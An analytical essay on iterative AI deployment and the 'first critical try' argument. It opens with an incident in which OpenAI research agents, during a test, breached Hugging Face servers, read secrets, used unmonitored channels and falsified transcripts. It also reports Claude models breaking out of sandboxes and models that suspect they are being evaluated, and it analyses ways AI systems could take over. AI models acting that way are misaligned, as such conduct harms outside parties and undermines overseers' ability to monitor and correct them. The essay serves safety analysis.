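Hugging Face did better at first. It had already detected and stopped the activity on its systems when OpenAI contacted it. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios reported that by then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within OpenAI, they had been able to read 956 stored secrets. Companies can replace stolen passwords but can't be sure of deleting every copy of private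 data. OpenAI said its customers' data and products were unaffected.

The company's response was much stronger after the attack. It isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed the release of its next major model, Astra, and paused some training. On 26 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) was still on hold. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had needed a reason to stop the evaluation, so the rule reverses the burden of proof that Brundage had complained about, at least for alarms inside the company.

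OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. These findings suggest that several safeguards were missing. Mowshowitz described a different problem, in which a capable model defeats all the safeguards. But OpenAI was testing against a kind of failure it already knew about. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, which is a reason to worry about any safeguard that relies on such records.

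The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues examined the attack, but OpenAI's planned repairs were outside its scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation of such an incident, including whether the developer's countermeasures address the root causes, could take weeks or months.

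OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it supports the company's argument in one respect, because a dangerous kind of failure appeared while people could still recover from it and other developers learned from it. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. None of these incidents was a first critical try, in which a failure could have ended people's ability to correct it. One of the investigators warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this might be the last major warning shot.

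The case gives less support to the premise that real use reveals what tests miss, because the damage came from a test the agents were taking. OpenAI also had enough information to investigate in May, before any outside company was involved. Passing on what one team had already seen would have helped more than further deployment.

### Better results and suspicious models

Anthropic has some of the clearest evidence that repeated correction works. It tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model was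 also better at finding software bugs, so Anthropic had not simply made it less capable.

However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

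Two hypothetical models both follow the rules whenever they suspect a test and break them 30 percent of the time when they don't. In 100 test runs, the older model suspects a test in 10 and breaks the rules in 27. The newer one suspects a test in 90 and breaks the rules in 3. The measured rate falls from 27 to 3 percent, but both models still break the rules 30 percent of the time in real use if neither suspects a test there.

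This is probably not the whole explanation for Anthropic's results. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent models, yet Claude Opus 5.5 broke out in almost as few scenarios, only 3.3 percent. A model that considers whether it is in a test may also behave the same way whatever it concludes. Still, developers can no longer take a good test result at face value. That strengthens the case for watching real use, but it also makes real use riskier, because developers know less about a model when they first release it.

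Anthropic has slightly raised its estimate of the danger. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

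METR reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

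This judgement matters for the premise that we can learn about the next system from today's. If models have avoided catastrophe because their safeguards work, their record is some reason to trust the same safeguards on a stronger model. But if they have avoided it because they aren't capable enough to cause one, the record is much less reassuring, since the next model will be more capable.

Abilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which draws on METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

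Outside evaluators should at least have more access in future. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The October review of misalignment risk began before this arrangement and did not benefit from it.

### Repair times and release dates

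The recent cases differ greatly in how long it took to find or repair the fault.

| Fault | What the time measures | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | From the update to the start of the rollback | 3 days |
| Unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents | From the first message to the first runs being stopped | 68 days |
| Mythos 5 leaving its sandbox | From Mythos 5 to the much lower rate in Mythos 5.2 | About 5 months |
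| A gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards | How long the gap went unnoticed | 11 months |

The last row concerns a classifier, a program that screens how people use a model. Anthropic used it as part of its protection against chemical and biological misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that when the company disclosed the gap, it also had to revise its earlier assessment of that risk. Users noticed a flattering chatbot within days because they saw it every time they opened the app. Nobody sees when a screening program misses something, so such faults can last much longer.

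New models arrive faster than some of these repairs. METR published its findings on Mythos 5 on 9 June and on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. At one release every 12 weeks, a developer could fix a fault like GPT-4o's long before the next model. If a fault took 68 days to stop, the developer would have about two weeks to understand and repair it before the next release. A fault that went unnoticed for 11 months would last through about four releases.

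Google has released models even faster. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would release about five models in 68 days.

Independent testing has to fit into the same schedule. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to run its own tests, which complemented information from Anthropic. That may be enough to check whether a model roughly follows the trend, but it is much less than the weeks or months that METR thinks a full investigation of a serious incident could take.

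Robert Trager advised releasing often and changing little each time, and four small updates may be safer than one large one. The number of releases matters less than how much more capable the systems become while people are finding and repairing a fault. A developer can limit that increase by repairing faster or by slowing down. OpenAI slowed down in August when it delayed Astra and paused its largest training run, which gave it time to catch up on repairs.

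Public release dates are also an incomplete measure of the pace. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

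## The argument that the first decisive failure is the last

After every AI failure up to December 2026, people were still able to respond. The best-known argument against relying on iterative deployment concerns a failure after which they could not. It has three premises:

1. At some point an AI system could, if its aims were wrong, take away people's ability to correct it.
2. That system, or the situation it is in, will differ in relevant ways from everything people tested beforehand.
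3. If it fails there, people get no second attempt.

The conclusion is that the methods for making AI safe must work the first time people truly need them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave an early version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He attributed most of the danger to the need to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. He did not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat human scientists who had 100 years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can study an AI safely only before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but that what they learn must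 still hold once it is.

### The Viking 1 lander

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the argument with cases from engineering and war. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) NASA's engineers knew that no technician could reach the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. After the lander had worked for six years, they sent an update on 11 November 1982 to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to fix the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

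The radio link had lowered *η* without bringing it to zero. It could carry a fix for many software faults, but not for a fault in the link itself. The AI equivalent of the link is whatever people would use to correct a system, such as monitoring, an off switch and staff who can still tell that something is wrong. The OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their own transcripts in July 2026 did minor damage to these means of correction.

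Losing Viking 1 ended one mission, and NASA went on to build other probes. The link probably gave the lander a better chance than it would have had without it. The case shows that a repair channel has to survive the failure it is there to repair, not that such channels are useless.

Two of Yudkowsky's other cases concern the second premise. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had vacuum chambers, experience with earlier probes and excellent knowledge of the physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced 11 months of leaking in zero gravity. France began building the Maginot Line in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. French generals expected a German advance through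 the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, long enough to move troops into position. In 1940 the Germans came through too fast for the French to respond, and France fell.

AI poses a difficulty that valves and forests do not. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Experiments on AI have the same weakness if the system understands its position. People can safely experiment only on systems that cannot overpower them, and a system that knows it would lose has a reason to behave well whatever its aims.

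### How iteration can fail without a decisive moment

Wentworth's argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is broader. He mentions the two reasons people usually give for expecting iterative design to fail, a sudden jump in capabilities and an AI that behaves well to deceive. But he thinks simpler failures are a more robust reason to expect this.

One way iterative deployment can fail is by hiding problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, and customers are no better off. He thinks training a model on human approval similarly fixes some faults and makes the rest harder to see. One AI system learned to hold a hand in front of a ball so that it appeared to human observers to have grasped the ball. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering was a mild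 example, because users' approval concealed the fault from OpenAI.

People may also not know what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator, it works perfectly, and the plans spread online before anybody asks whether the design could easily become a bomb. Testing the generator would not have prompted anyone to ask. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use. People could consult experts, but that helps only if they can tell good experts from bad ones.

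The last reason is that trial and error improves whatever people measure. Wentworth borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A campaigner can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder to improve this way, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was good. A company could improve an AI adviser's approval ratings for years without learning whether its advice was good.

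None of these three failures requires an AI to seize power, and some leave time to recover. Governments eventually took lead out of petrol, for example, but could not undo the harm to people who had already breathed it. These failures matter to the critical try argument mainly because they show how a long record of apparently successful fixes could be misleading.

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the post treats iteration as either working or failing, when iteration could reduce the danger by some amount that may or may not be enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults anyway, for commercial reasons, so alignment researchers add little by helping. That may help researchers choose what to work on, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone deciding whether to release a system needs to know how much danger remains after all the fixes, whoever made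 them.

### Does there have to be a critical try?

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) notes that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since someone who wrongly believes it contains no deadly poison will not be able to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the water is almost certainly safe. The three premises therefore show that failure would be final, but to conclude that a release is too dangerous, one also needs a reason to think that failure is reasonably likely.

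Carlsmith takes the critical try to be the first time AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Who could disempower people | Prospects for preventing it |
| --- | --- |
| One AI agent acting alone | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single agent |
| Several agents working together | Harder, but people could limit communication between agents and rely less on some agents to restrain others |
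| Several agents seeking power separately over a short period | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating is not enough |
| Several agents seeking power separately over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to correct one failure before the next |

The first two are linked. To stop a superintelligent hacker, people might need superintelligent AI to run their defences. No single agent could then take over, but the hacker and the defending AIs might if they joined forces. Carlsmith mentions several ways to avoid this, including defensive tools that are not agents and technology that favours defence over attack. He also suggests denying agents any unmonitored way to communicate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had found an unmonitored channel, so preventing this will take more care than developers have shown so far.

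Agents could also act at the same time without communicating. A war or natural disaster might make seizing power more attractive to many of them at once, and one agent's visible attempt might prompt others to join in.

The first premise is therefore not inevitable, and people can work to make it false. But Carlsmith thinks that if developers keep building more capable agents and using them throughout the economy and the military, some group of agents will probably reach this position eventually. People may not know when it happens. METR rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and Carlsmith notes that relying on a claim that an AI can't do something is itself a critical try with respect to that claim.

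### How different the real case would be

OpenAI expects progress to be continuous, which would make each system similar to the one before it. Yudkowsky replies that continuous progress can still leave no time to adapt, as when the German army crossed the border one battalion after another and France had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions. A step just like the previous one can also make a change permanent, as with the eighth of the ten offices.

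Carlsmith observes that people sometimes succeed at something complex on the first attempt, as with the Moon landing. They do so by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. The question is whether AI developers can do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that being "first" is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit faced conditions that no earlier rocket had. A space capsule identical to ten that have flown safely faces almost nothing new, even with a different crew.

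Kokotajlo thinks the critical AI system will be well towards the unfamiliar end, for three reasons. Developers usually change several things about a model at once. A capable model may be able to tell whether it really controls a research programme or is in a test designed to look that way. And a model that honestly meant to follow its instructions might change its mind after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself about questions that no test had covered.

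There is already some evidence for the second, since Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be in a test. The third is harder to assess because no one has yet run such a large group of very capable AIs for long.

A theoretical paper from July 2026, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, gives conditions under which catastrophic outcomes remain possible for a wide class of alignment tests. It concedes that, on an optimistic reading, this result shows only that such outcomes exist, not that they are likely. Passing these tests therefore cannot rule out catastrophe in the paper's model, but it can still be good evidence of safety.

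### Early failures and partial failures

The main hope is that systems with bad aims will reveal them while they are still weak. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, wrote in the discussion of *Irretrievability* that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can do it competently, "giving us some chances to iterate." Carlsmith likewise suggests that people might catch an AI trying to take over and learn from that. He adds that the ability to take over comes in degrees. Each system in a series might have a better chance of succeeding than the last, so an early attempt would probably fail and serve as a warning.

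A system that reasons well, however, would wait until it was likely to succeed, so early attempts will come mainly from systems that are reckless or misjudge their position. These attempts warn developers, but the value of the warning depends on how developers respond. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have dangerous aims, and early versions of 15 of them misbehave visibly. If developers fix the underlying cause each time, only 5 dangerous systems remain. Training away only the visible behaviour would leave all 20 dangerous while making all 100 look safe, which is the hidden problem Wentworth describes.

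Some strategies are meant to make failure easier to reverse. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on its alignment blog, compares safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can aim to catch and fix misalignment. If this works, a release that would have been a critical try becomes one whose failure developers can correct.

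Yudkowsky would say that the bumpers are part of the same single attempt, because if a safeguard fails against the first system able to defeat it, people can't go back and install a better one. He is right that the safeguard then has to work the first time. But bumpers still lower the risk unless whatever defeats one also defeats the rest, which is what Mowshowitz fears about stacked safeguards.

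### Learning something and learning enough

People often confuse the claim that the critical try has to succeed with the claim that no one can learn anything useful before it. Christiano, who said he accepted the first claim but rejected the second, accused Yudkowsky of often equivocating between them.

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the second claim as well. He writes that NASA learned from its earlier probes, and that Mars Observer might have failed even sooner without that experience. He thinks people will not learn enough, which is a third claim that the first does not imply.

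Suppose a critical try would have a 50% chance of failing without any preparation, and ten years of work on weaker systems reduces that to 5%. That work would be among the most valuable research ever done, but a 5% chance of permanently losing control would still be a very good reason not to proceed. Someone impressed by the research and someone alarmed by the remaining risk could agree on both figures.

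Marks says his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about quantities like these. He thinks work on weaker systems can substantially change the chance of catastrophe, depending on how long people have, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He complains that Yudkowsky's writing doesn't address the most plausible reasons for expecting such work to help. The essay's historical cases can't settle the disagreement, because they show that preparation sometimes falls short but not how often it would with AI.

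Even Kokotajlo, who is pessimistic, would expect people to succeed about two times in three if the only problems were one critical try and ordinary overoptimism. But he expects several such tries, and also poor understanding of how AI works, company secrecy and intense competition, so he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if the companies go ahead with their current plans. Most of his pessimism therefore depends on conditions that people could change.

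Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the preparation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the later training of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored close to the released Opus 4.8 on an alignment test. The automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour on one chip. But this works when people can already measure the fault. According to the paper, some faults are too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test, yet could become dangerous in their successors.

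*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated alignment research could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor AI systems notice. People would then go ahead with the critical try, wrongly believing they were ready. This is more worrying than if automated researchers looked for a way to align the next system and found none, because people would at least know they had failed and could stop.

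### A limited number of tries

People sometimes get several chances to practise before a deadline, which is more than one try but not unlimited tries. Yudkowsky gives the example of a shoe company whose founders can redesign a shoe many times, but each attempt uses up money, and they can't start again once the money runs out. AI developers can likewise correct many models that are too weak to take over, but only until they build one that is strong enough to do so.

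Suppose again that 20 of 100 systems would have a fatal fault, and that each round of testing and repair removes a quarter of the faults that remain. About 3.6 faulty systems are left after six rounds, and 0.6 after twelve. Now suppose that 6 of the 20 faults cannot appear until a system is powerful enough to take over. About 8.5 faulty systems are then left after six rounds and 6.4 after twelve, and more rounds could not bring the number below 6.

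More time is therefore very valuable if most faults can appear in practice, but much less so if many cannot. In that case, people should work on ways to expose the hidden faults, such as more realistic tests or methods for examining a model's internal workings. Delay could still help if they used the time for this.

Not knowing the deadline leaves more faults unfixed on average. If all 20 faults can appear in practice and the deadline is equally likely to come after two rounds or ten, an average of about 6.2 faults remain, compared with 3.6 if developers are certain to get six rounds. The average is higher because rounds seven to ten remove fewer faults than rounds three to six. Developers who can't tell when the critical try will come should therefore do the most important work early.

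### Why a learner that tries everything gets destroyed

Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem. An agent acts in an unfamiliar world and learns from the rewards it receives, but some actions lead to traps it can never escape. Most theories of learning assume there are no traps, so the agent can try everything and make up for its mistakes later.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent with no other information can only guess which is which, so no learning method can guarantee that it will do well.

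In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents guaranteed to eventually learn to do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any world that a computer could simulate. They prove that such an agent will almost certainly either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. This result is surprising because the requirement seems modest. An agent already in a trap meets it by making the best of the trap.

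The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up a course of action after 50 attempts. In another possible world, identical so far, the 51st attempt would bring the highest possible rewards forever. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so to keep its guarantee in the second world, it has to continue in both. If something it keeps trying has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1 percent.

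The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also covers only agents with this guarantee. A more cautious agent may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and accepted that he would never know.

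### Learners that ask for help

An agent can do better if it has a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to ask. During exploration, it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, the possible situations fall into many groups, and advice about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks too rarely gets no advice about most groups, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and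 the agent makes enough of them that catastrophe becomes almost certain.

The result changes if advice carries over between similar situations and the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Over time, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's then approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards in a world with traps.

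These guarantees can be very slow to take effect. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas in the 2024 paper allow about 100,000 questions in a million steps and an extra 1 percent risk of catastrophe if one number is enough to describe a situation. If it takes ten numbers, the limits rise to about 720,000 questions and 52 percent. A real agent might do much better than these upper limits, but real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe.

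*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round it either follows the policy, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or does nothing, which scores zero and teaches it nothing. If situations vary in how far they are from the familiar ones, the agent can learn by acting in those that are close enough and doing nothing in the rest. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to explore, and its best strategy is always to do nothing.

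*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent designed to avoid novelty. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a reward of −*L*, a very large loss, as also possible. Once it has come to expect high rewards, the possible loss from trying something new far outweighs the possible gain. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

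They prove that if *L* is large enough, the agent will never cause a given kind of event unless a mentor has done so first. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so more complicated events need a larger *L*. The agent also avoids causing new events that would be good. No computer could run it exactly as defined, though researchers might be able to approximate it. The agent could also build a successor without the same constraints, and the mentor might be unable to stop that successor even after taking control of the original agent. That would be much like the loss of Viking 1, because people could no longer reach the system they needed to correct.

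### From agents to institutions

No company or government has or needs the guarantee that dooms the agents in the 2020 theorem. The theorem also concerns unlimited time and agents that have to be ready for every computable world, whereas people already know a lot about their own world. But a developer that always released its next system because only release could show whether that system was safe would be behaving like the doomed agents.

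The results about mentors apply best where someone already knows how to act safely, such as a surgeon who can supervise a surgical robot. Nobody has experience safely managing a superintelligence, so there may be no mentor to ask on the critical try. Plaut and colleagues write that if a high-stakes use of AI has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that use altogether.

The assumption that knowledge carries over between similar situations is close to the opposite of the critical try argument's second premise. Cautious learning can work if what people learn from weaker systems applies to the decisive one. Otherwise, more experience of the same kind won't help. The theorems don't establish which is the case for AI.

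Another difference is that doing nothing carries no penalty in the model, whereas a real delay by an institution may lead to deaths. However, the agent in the model learns nothing while it holds back. People who hold back a system can still study it, and they can learn from other people's failures if there are survivors to report them.

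## How risk adds up over many releases, and when to stop

A developer who deploys iteratively takes a similar gamble again and again. Suppose each release has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten releases safely is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 percent, which leaves a 9.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Over 100 releases, that chance rises to 63 percent. At one release every 12 weeks, ten releases take a little over two years. Several companies release models, and a catastrophe from any of them counts, so the world gets through ten releases much sooner.

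Whether the risk rises or falls with each release matters more than where it starts. A risk that starts at 1 percent and halves with each release never reaches 2 percent in total, however many releases follow. One that starts at 0.1 percent and doubles each time reaches only 3 percent in total after five releases, but 72 percent after ten. A constant risk of 1 percent per release adds up to 4.9 percent after five releases, so at that point the doubling risk still looks better.

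Iterative deployment is supposed to produce the first pattern, because developers repair faults between releases. Growing capabilities push towards the second. Both effects are probably happening at once. For example, Anthropic's models have become much better at staying in their sandbox, while the company has raised its rating of the risk from misalignment.

The 63 percent figure also assumes that each release's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that developers are unsure about something all the releases share, such as whether their training method works. If there is a 50 percent chance that every release is safe and a 50 percent chance that each has a 2 percent risk, the first release still has a 1 percent risk, but the total risk over 100 releases is 43 percent.

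### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer has made 50 releases without a catastrophe. If the risk were 6 percent per release, a run of 50 clean releases would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so at the usual 95 percent confidence we can rule out risks higher than about 6 percent, but not a risk of 5 percent. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean releases. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 clean releases, and 0.1 percent would take about 3,000.

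The 6 percent is an upper limit, and the best estimate may be much lower. For events this rare, the estimate depends heavily on what people believed about the risk before the first release. Someone who initially thought every level of risk equally likely would put the risk of the 51st release at 1 in 52, or about 1.9 percent. Someone who had good reasons to think catastrophe very unlikely would put it lower still.

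All this assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones. If 45 of the 50 systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their aims, only the other five are evidence about the risk, and the limit rises from 6 to 45 percent. METR's judgement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their abilities were limited suggests that much of the record so far comes from systems that were too weak.

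Near misses can be more informative because there are more of them. Suppose 10 of the 50 releases led to a serious breach that people contained, and that one in 50 serious breaches is beyond repair. The risk of an irreparable breach is then 20 percent times 2 percent, or 0.4 percent per release. This estimate is weak because nobody has measured the one-in-50 rate for AI, but a developer who investigates each breach can at least learn how close it came to being irreparable.

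### A rule for each release

A developer can decide on each release separately, and go ahead if

benefit + information value > probability of catastrophe × loss.

The benefit is what people gain from having the system now instead of after the next decision. With a benefit of 5, an information value of 3 and a loss of 1,000, the developer can tolerate up to a 0.8 percent probability of that loss.

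The information value should include only what people couldn't learn without the release. If laboratory research would provide two of the three units anyway, the release adds one, and the tolerable probability falls to 0.6 percent. (What people can learn only by holding back is quasi-option value, and it counts against releasing.)

In the series that starts at 0.1 percent and doubles, the first three releases pass and the fourth only breaks even. A developer who stops after the third has taken a total risk of 0.7 percent, compared with 72 percent for one who had committed to ten releases in advance. But the rule helps only if somebody notices that the risk is doubling.

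The probability in the rule has to be an average over every possibility, including that the developer's analysis is wrong. Suppose the analysis gives a risk of 0.1 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a serious mistake and the real risk is 20 percent. The average is then about 1.1 percent, which is too high. Almost all of it comes from the possible mistake, so refining the 0.1 percent figure would help little unless it also made a mistake less likely.

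The rule can permit a very large total risk. A constant risk of 0.7 percent per release passes every time, because each release gains 8 and has an expected loss of 7, yet after 100 releases the chance of a catastrophe is about 50 percent. The arithmetic is correct if the loss is 1,000 and includes everything that later releases would have brought. People who find a 50 percent chance unacceptable either think the loss is greater than 1,000 or want a cap on total risk. A cap of 1 percent over 100 releases would allow only about 0.01 percent for each. But a developer could use up the allowance on early releases that bring little benefit.

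### How large is the loss?

People can use the cost of repair and compensation to estimate the loss from many harms. Economists also put a value on the risk of death, based on what people will pay to reduce it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a typical American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, or $250,000 for each remaining year. The yearly figure is about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

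Adding up such figures for everyone alive gives a very large but finite loss. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. That adds nothing to the loss on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people, but it may be most of the loss on an impersonal view. If counting future generations raised the loss from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the tolerable probability would fall from 0.8 percent to 0.0008 percent. People who agree on every fact about a system could therefore disagree about whether to release it because they count future generations differently.

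### Growth against extinction

Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for one more year raises all future consumption by 10 percent. It also adds a 1 percent chance of losing a future in which each year of life is worth six years of consumption, an expected loss equal to 6 percent of future consumption. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so the society should keep running the AI.

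As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. Eventually a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The society should then stop because people have more to lose, even though the risk hasn't changed and nobody has seen a warning.

How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (logarithmic utility), the society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone each year, the comparison is 10 against 12, so in both cases the society should never start.

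In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts the AI. With a relative risk aversion of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent, because wellbeing has a ceiling in this model. Longer lives make up for a risk of death much better than more consumption does. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

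Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting could let people make the AI safer, though he notes that this might justify a delay. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added this possibility to the model. According to a correction in August 2025, the original program had looked for the best pause only among similar pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases where it had not been before. People can easily make the same mistake without a computer program, because waiting one more month may not be worthwhile even when waiting five years is.

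### Bostrom's risky surgery

The best-known recent argument against long delays also rests on the prospect of longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than playing Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually.

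His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

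(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97 percent.

Most of that figure comes from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. For the sake of the analysis, Bostrom also adopts a person-affecting view, in which the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. He leaves the impersonal view for future work, and writes that his calculations don't support any particular policy on their own.

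A real choice would include launching later, when safety research has reduced the risk. In Bostrom's second model, people should wait until the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk.

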